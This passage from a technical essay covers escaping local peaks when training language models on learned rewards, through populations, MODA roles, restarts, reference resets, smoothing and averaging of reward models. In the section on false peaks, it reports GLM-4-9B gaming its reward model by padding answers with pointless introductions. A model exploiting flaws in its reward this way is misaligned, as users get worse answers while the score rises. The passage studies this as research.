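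The search can get stuck if the grid sorts answers by the wrong traits. If it sorts the same answers only by length, a casual, plain answer fills each cell. Every answer one change away from these two scores lower than the answer already in its cell, so the search never finds one that scores above 3. Adding a cell for every combination of features would solve this, but with ten yes/no features the grid would have 1,024 cells and the search would have to visit nearly every candidate.

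### Learning which differences matter to people

For images and text, it is often unclear which traits to use. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn them from comparisons. A judge sees three images and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. A small network then places each image on a two-dimensional map, with this loss for each judgement:

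max(0, m + distance to the similar image − distance to the other image)

The loss is zero once the other image is farther from the first image than the similar one is by at least the margin m. MAP-Elites uses the map as its grid. The method updates the map four times during the search, because judgements about poor early candidates may not apply well to later candidates. The feedback determines only what counts as different, and a separate score measures quality.

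The researchers first tested this on a simulated robot arm with ten joints, where the traits that matter are the coordinates of its tip. They used the true coordinates to simulate 1,000 judgements. Over the whole search, the method scored 72.5 on a measure that combines quality and coverage, close to the 74.8 that MAP-Elites scored with the true traits. The method scored 54.5 when it learned its map only once, at the start.

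For images, the method searched the random inputs to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Quality scores came from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a prompt, and similarity judgements came from DreamSim, a model trained on about 20,000 human judgements. The baseline generated 2,000 random images, as many as the method did, and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores.

| Measure, for prompts about a single subject | Random images, best 400 | Quality diversity |
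|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Average distance between images | 0.405 | 0.517 |
| Users who preferred the set | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Users who found it more diverse | 24.8% | 66.7% |

DreamSim supplied both the training judgements and the distances in the table, so the users' choices are stronger evidence. Both methods used the same number of images, but the quality-diversity method also used 10,000 similarity judgements. The baseline selected images only by CLIP score, so part of the gain may come from sorting images by kind before choosing the best. Sorting the 2,000 random images into the same grid would show how much the search itself adds.

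### Islands of programs

The best-known searches that combine populations with language models look for computer programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2024) introduced FunSearch. A language model receives programs from one island of the population and writes a new one, which a computer runs and scores. Periodically, the search clears the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from a good program on a surviving island. AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites.

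Both systems rely on scores that a computer calculates. For example, if the task is to find a large set of points that satisfies some rule, a program can check the rule and count the points. Such scores are unlikely to have the false peaks of a learned reward. The discoveries are therefore good evidence that language models can propose useful mutations, but weak evidence about populations that optimize learned rewards. They also don't show how much the islands contributed, which would require a comparison with a single population that tried as many programs.

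### Several modes in one policy

Training many separate language models is expensive. MODA, a method from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), trains one model to act as a small population. The model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3". A learned reward model scores the quality of each answer. Answers of sufficient quality also earn a diversity reward, equal to half their embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. The quality threshold depends on the scores of five answers from the model before training:

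threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If those scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer can therefore earn the diversity reward even if it scores below the old model's average.

Roles let one policy hold several peaks. In the example with peaks worth 1 and 0.8, even a policy that chooses tone and content independently could give formal, technical answers in one role and casual, plain ones in another. But if both roles started at p = q = 0.4, the quality reward alone would lead both to the lower peak, so the diversity reward would have to push them apart.

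The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its written reasoning turned off. One baseline was DivPO, a version of DPO that trains the model to favor rare, good answers over common, poor ones.

| Model | Embedding distance, open-ended chat | Embedding distance, scientific hypotheses | Quality of hypotheses | Accuracy on seven general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.132 | 0.144 | 4.03 | 62.9% |
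| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.198 | 3.89 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.482 | 0.547 | 3.80 | 73.2% |

The MODA model named 40 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, up from 18 before training. On a task of proposing new research ideas, however, embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, while DivPO reached 0.233.

The accuracy gain comes from answers without a role, and more than four-fifths of it comes from two multiple-choice tests. With written reasoning turned on, average accuracy rose by only one point, and embedding distance on open-ended chat reached 0.909, so answers to the same prompt had almost nothing in common by this measure. On a separate novelty test, answer quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

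Using several roles may matter less than the diversity reward. In comparisons on open-ended chat, a model trained with a single role reached an embedding distance of 0.239, and MODA reached 0.257. Adding roles to the untrained model's prompts gave only 0.145. MODA's figure here is about half the one in the table, perhaps because these models trained for two passes through the data instead of four.

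Two passes take about 24 hours on four H200 GPUs. MODA and the baselines trained for the same number of passes in the main experiment, but this doesn't equalise compute because the methods generate and score different numbers of answers. We found no study that compared a population of language-model policies with a single policy at equal compute on the same learned reward.

### Better search can find more false peaks

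The main objection to populations is that they may exploit a flawed reward more thoroughly than a single climber would. Suppose errors in the learned reward make one candidate in 1,000 a false peak that scores above every good answer. A search that examines 100 random candidates has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding one, while a search that examines 10,000 almost certainly will. If members copy the highest scorer, the false peak then takes over the population. A MAP-Elites grid limits the damage to the cells that contain false peaks, but in each of those cells it keeps the false peak with the highest score.

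The MODA experiments show how easily this can happen. Rewarding only diversity raised embedding distance to 0.993 but reduced accuracy with roles to 10.7 per cent. Rewarding quality and diversity together without a threshold also failed when diversity had a large weight. Even under the full method, another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to exploit the reward model's tolerance of long answers by adding pointless introductions, and its quality on the novelty test fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the introductions recovered only about 40 per cent of the loss.

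A second, independent reward can catch many of these errors. If it also overrates one candidate in 1,000, but its errors are independent of the first's, both overrate only one candidate in a million. A search through 10,000 candidates then has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that both overrate. If the two rewards share half their errors, perhaps because they were trained on judgements from the same raters, that chance rises to more than 99 per cent. Human judgements of the final candidates, or a program that checks them, are therefore better safeguards than a second reward model trained on the same data.

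Members of a population can also climb different rewards. The earlier groups A and B wanted opposite kinds of answer, so developers could train a separate policy on each group's choices. Each policy would then climb a reward with a single peak and give its group the answers that group likes best. Developers would first need to know which group each rater belonged to.

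## Do restarts, larger moves and smoother rewards help?

A search without a population can also get past a lower peak by restarting, taking larger steps or climbing a different version of the reward.

### How many restarts are enough?

If one run reaches a good basin with probability p, the chance that at least one of m independent runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each independent run succeeds with probability p, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes 5 runs at p = 0.5, 59 at p = 0.05 and 299 at p = 0.01. When p is small, the number is about 3/p. That many runs is practical for a program that edits prompts, but rarely for training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so 59 such runs would take about 944,000 GPU-hours.

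An average p can also mislead. The same arithmetic applies to best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and Huang and colleagues average its failure rate over prompts instead of using one rate for all. Suppose p is 0.1 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.05, but 59 runs will almost always include a success on the first half and never on the second, so the overall success rate is about 50 per cent.

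Training runs that start from the same pretrained model may all have no chance of success. In the earlier example, the independent-feature policy that started at p = q = 0.4 always ended at the worse peak under exact gradients, so repeating the run would not help. If each run started from random values of the two probabilities, 60 per cent of runs would reach the better peak, and at least one of three runs would reach it 94 per cent of the time. A new random seed changes which answers a language model samples, but not where training starts. To vary the start, developers could first fine-tune copies of the model on different examples.

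Restarts don't help when the narrow policy is the exact optimum, because every successful run would end there. They also waste effort if the search was still climbing slowly. If developers pick the winner by the learned reward, more runs mean more chances to pick a false peak.

### Resetting the reference model

A full restart discards what the policy has learned. A partial reset keeps the policy's weights and changes another part of the training setup, usually the reference model in the KL penalty.

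Huang and colleagues explain why penalizing distance from a fixed reference model can be a poor safeguard. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference to become very good, but if the penalty is weak enough to allow a very good policy, the best answers can become extremely rare during training. They instead train in rounds with a strong penalty, using the latest policy as the reference for the next round.

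If each round gets close enough to its own optimum, then for most prompts the policy provably always gives the best answers at least half as often as the starting model did. In a worst-case example, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the required accuracy when the reference is fixed, but only as a power of the accuracy with resets.

Their guarantees for complete algorithms mostly assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features that set the policy's probabilities. The independent-feature policy breaks this assumption because its reward depends on how tone and content interact. If it starts at p = q = 0.4 and trains in rounds with β = 0.5, the resets gradually move it to the worse peak. That peak's share of its answers is 57 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

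Resets also don't preserve diversity. If each round reaches its exact optimum, T rounds at β produce the same policy as one round at β/T. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore narrow the policy as much as one round at β = 0.01.

### What resets did in long training runs

ProRL, the recipe in *Scaling Up RL*, replaced the reference model with a copy of a recent policy and cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients at the same time. The tasks were mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, all with answers that a program could check.

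Scores on a set of programming contest problems fell sharply when the researchers extended the first stage of training without a reset, but validation scores continued to improve when they reset the reference and the optimiser and kept the same set-up. This is the study's closest attempt at isolating the reset, but it cannot separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimiser.

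Later stages combined resets with new data, a penalty for answers that failed to stop, more samples per prompt and a longer token limit. Over all stages of training, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. Scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points, partly because the original model had put its answers in the wrong format.

*FABSVer* (2026) describes a similar plateau in training for mathematical reasoning. Late in training, the reward rose slowly and the KL divergence hardly increased, which the researchers took as a sign that the fixed reference was constraining the policy. They replaced the reference with the current policy, which reset the divergence to zero and let the policy change further.

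Dropping the penalty is a simpler way to get that room. In an experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the penalty pulled the policy back towards its reference in the second stage of training, and accuracy on competition problems then improved little. The team trained its released models without the penalty at any stage.

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, trained a model in a single stage with no penalty and no resets. They started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as ProRL-V2, the successor to ProRL, and used about half as much compute. Their model averaged 54.87 per cent on nine mathematics tests, against 53.08 per cent for ProRL-V2, and its reward rose steadily for more than 4,000 steps. Long training therefore doesn't require resets. The comparison doesn't show that resets are useless, though, because JustRL also allowed longer answers and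 trained only on mathematics, while ProRL-V2 trained on several subjects.

It is also unclear whether ProRL-V2 escaped a local peak. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. On physics problems, at the token limit used in training, ProRL-V2's whole gain came from finishing its answers in time. For JustRL, which started from the same base model, about a third of the gain came from higher accuracy on finished answers. Across all 20 models, problems that the starting model had failed in all eight tries contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. These results are consistent with a policy that got better at using its existing abilities, and they give little evidence of a jump to a distant peak.

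### Larger moves

Allowing larger moves gives each candidate more neighbours. If the search can still make all the small moves, the extra neighbours can remove peaks but never add them.

*Getting higher on rugged landscapes* (Trujillo, Banse and Beslon, 2022) studied inversions, a larger move that occurs in DNA. An inversion cuts out a segment, flips it and puts it back on the opposite strand. The paper's model uses two letters instead of four, and an inversion changes every letter in the segment and reverses their order, so 00 becomes 11. Inverting one letter is the same as an ordinary single change.

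A string of ten letters has ten neighbours under single changes and between 45 and 91 under inversions. With these counts, the expected number of peaks in a House-of-Cards landscape falls from 93 under single changes to 20 under inversions.

The researchers then ran uphill walks on NK landscapes with 100 features. The table shows the average height where the walks ended. The middle rows use whichever K gave each method its best result.

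| Interactions | Single changes | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Between nearby features | 0.707 | 0.747 |
| Between randomly chosen features | 0.722 | 0.732 |
| Among all features | 0.579 | 0.610 |

Inversions helped most when features interacted with their neighbors. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that an inversion can then change a whole interacting group without disturbing the rest. When interactions were chosen at random, the two methods ended at about the same height unless K was about 40 or higher.

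Even an inversion in the right place can fail to move a search from one peak to the other, depending on how the traits are coded. If tone and content are coded so that the two peaks are 00 and 11, one inversion connects them, but if the peaks are coded as 01 and 10, it does not, because inverting the pair 01 gives 01 again.

Larger moves are also less predictable. The scores of neighbouring strings differed more under inversions, and by this measure a landscape with K = 1 was about as rough under inversions as one with K = 50 under single changes. The search must also try more candidates to confirm that it has reached a peak. A string of 100 letters has 100 single changes but up to 9,901 inversions, though inverting segments of up to about 16 letters gave most of the benefit. The study compared final heights, not the number of candidates tried.

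A program that edits answers would do the equivalent by rewriting a paragraph's tone and content together. A larger step size in policy training is a different kind of change, and Chung and colleagues found that it made early commitment more common.

### Smoothing the learned scores

Smoothing keeps the moves and changes the heights. Kirjner, Samusevich and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes*, did this for learned protein landscapes in five steps:

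1. Train a network to predict fitness from a small set of measured proteins.
2. Make random mutants of those proteins and use the network to score them, until there are 250,000 sequences.
3. Link each sequence to the ones that differ from it by the fewest edits.
4. Replace the scores with new ones that stay close to the old but differ less between linked sequences.
5. Train a new network on the smoothed scores and search with that.

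The fourth step minimises

Σ (new score − old score)² + γ · Σ (difference between linked new scores)²

where the first sum runs over sequences and the second over links. A larger γ gives a smoother landscape.

In the harder tests, the training data came from the least fit 30 per cent of proteins, all at least seven mutations away from the top 1 per cent. One protein was GFP, which glows green, and the other was part of AAV, a virus used to deliver genes. The table gives the median fitness of the proposed proteins, scaled so that the best known fitness is 1.

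| Search method | GFP, unsmoothed | GFP, smoothed | AAV, unsmoothed | AAV, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided sampling | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CbAS | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AdaLead | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PEX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The gains for gradient-guided sampling are large, but the fitness values came from a neural network, and nobody made these proteins in a laboratory. That network was trained on the full dataset and had the same architecture as the one that guided the search, so the two might share errors. Kirjner and colleagues also found that smoothing greatly improved predictions for unseen proteins, so better predictions may explain as much of the gain as fewer peaks do. The proteins proposed by gradient-guided sampling also became less varied. For AAV, the typical distance between two of them fell from 12.0 edits to 4.5.

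### What smoothing removes

On a complete landscape of yes/no features where each link changes one feature, smoothing with parameter γ divides the part of the score that comes from single features by 1 + 2γ, and the part that comes from interactions among k features by 1 + 2kγ. At γ = 1, single-feature effects shrink to a third of their original size and ten-feature interactions to a twenty-first.

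Independent errors consist mostly of interactions among many features, so smoothing shrinks them much more than it shrinks a steady slope. In the earlier example with 20 features and D/s = 1, independent errors gave the learned reward about 14,900 peaks. Smoothing with γ = 1 would leave almost exactly one, at the right answer. But this ideal case requires a separate score for each of a million answers, and a reward model's errors are usually smoother than independent errors already.

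Smoothing the reward does not correct an erroneous fixed bonus for length. The bonus depends on a single feature, so smoothing shrinks it by the same factor as the real preferences for single features, and the peak stays in the wrong place.

Smoothing also does not reliably remove peaks caused by pairs of features. In the original table of eight answers, formality adds 1 point on average, but its interaction with content takes 2 points from plain answers. However large γ is, the factor by which the interaction shrinks is less than twice the factor for the average effect, so formality still lowers a plain answer's score and the lower peak survives.

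Smoothing can erase a peak that people want. Suppose each of ten features adds 1 point, so the answer with all ten scores 10. One answer that lacks two of them would score 8, but raters find that combination especially good and value it at 11, which makes it the global peak. At γ = 1 its smoothed score is lower than those of two neighbours, and a search that follows the smoothed reward misses it and ends at the answer worth 10. The loss here is only 1 point, but it would be larger if the best answer were more exceptional and further from the others. In the protein experiments, raising γ to 10 made results worse for AAV but not for GFP, and Kirjner and colleagues call the choice of γ the biggest limitation of their method.

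### Averaging several reward models

Averaging models reduces errors without flattening real interactions, provided the models' errors fall in different places. If m models have independent errors, each with standard deviation s, the error of their average has standard deviation s/√m. The next table applies this to the earlier formula for false peaks, with ten features that don't interact and D/s = 1 for each model.

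| Reward used | Expected peaks |
|---|---|
| One model | 41 |
| Average of nine, independent errors | 1.5 |
| Average of nine, half of the error variance shared | 23 |
| Average of unlimited models, half shared | 20 |

Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors, and the last row shows that adding more of them soon stops helping. Developers would also have to put the models on a common scale, or the model with the largest score gaps would dominate.

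Averaging can even add a peak, as it did when the earlier groups A and B wanted opposite kinds of answer.

### Changing the reward during the search

A search can also alternate between rewards instead of averaging them. *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes* (Wang and Dai, 2019) studied pairs of NK landscapes with 12 features. The second landscape in each pair kept the contributions of some features and reversed the sign of the rest. A greedy walk climbed to a peak on one landscape, then continued on the other, and kept alternating in this way.

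A search that switches between two landscapes can settle only on a peak they share, because at any other peak the next switch makes an uphill step available. Switching worked best when the landscapes were moderately similar. Nearly identical landscapes trapped the search in the same places, and if the landscapes had no peaks in common, the search never settled. Shared peaks were not always good. With K = 3, they were higher on average than other peaks only if the landscapes shared at least 9 of the 12 contributions.

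Alternating between two learned reward models could help a search avoid false peaks if the models share real peaks but not false ones. Two models with 20 features, D/s = 3 and independent errors have about 45 peaks each. The truly best answer is a peak of both models 71 per cent of the time, while they share only about 0.01 false peaks on average. A search that alternates between them would therefore almost never settle on a false peak, though it might never settle at all. If the models shared their errors, they would share their false peaks too.

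Collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers changes the reward in a more directed way, by correcting it on the kind of answers the policy now gives. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranked such answers more accurately than one trained on answers from an existing dataset. The two answers in a fresh pair also tend to be more alike than those in a random pair. This can help, because comparing neighbours instead of random pairs removed all the false peaks in the earlier example with ten optional features.

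Developers need a moderate number of comparisons if they check only the peaks that training reaches. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5 relative to a neighbour that raters like equally well. With about 64 comparisons, developers could estimate the true gap with a standard error of 0.25, which is enough to reveal the error. Checking all ten neighbours would take 640. The policy may then climb to another false peak, so developers have to repeat the check as training goes on.

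New comparisons between a policy's answers provide little information once the policy has collapsed. If it gives the same answer 98 per cent of the time, 96 per cent of random pairs contain that answer twice. In that case, raters would also need to see answers from an earlier, more varied version of the model.
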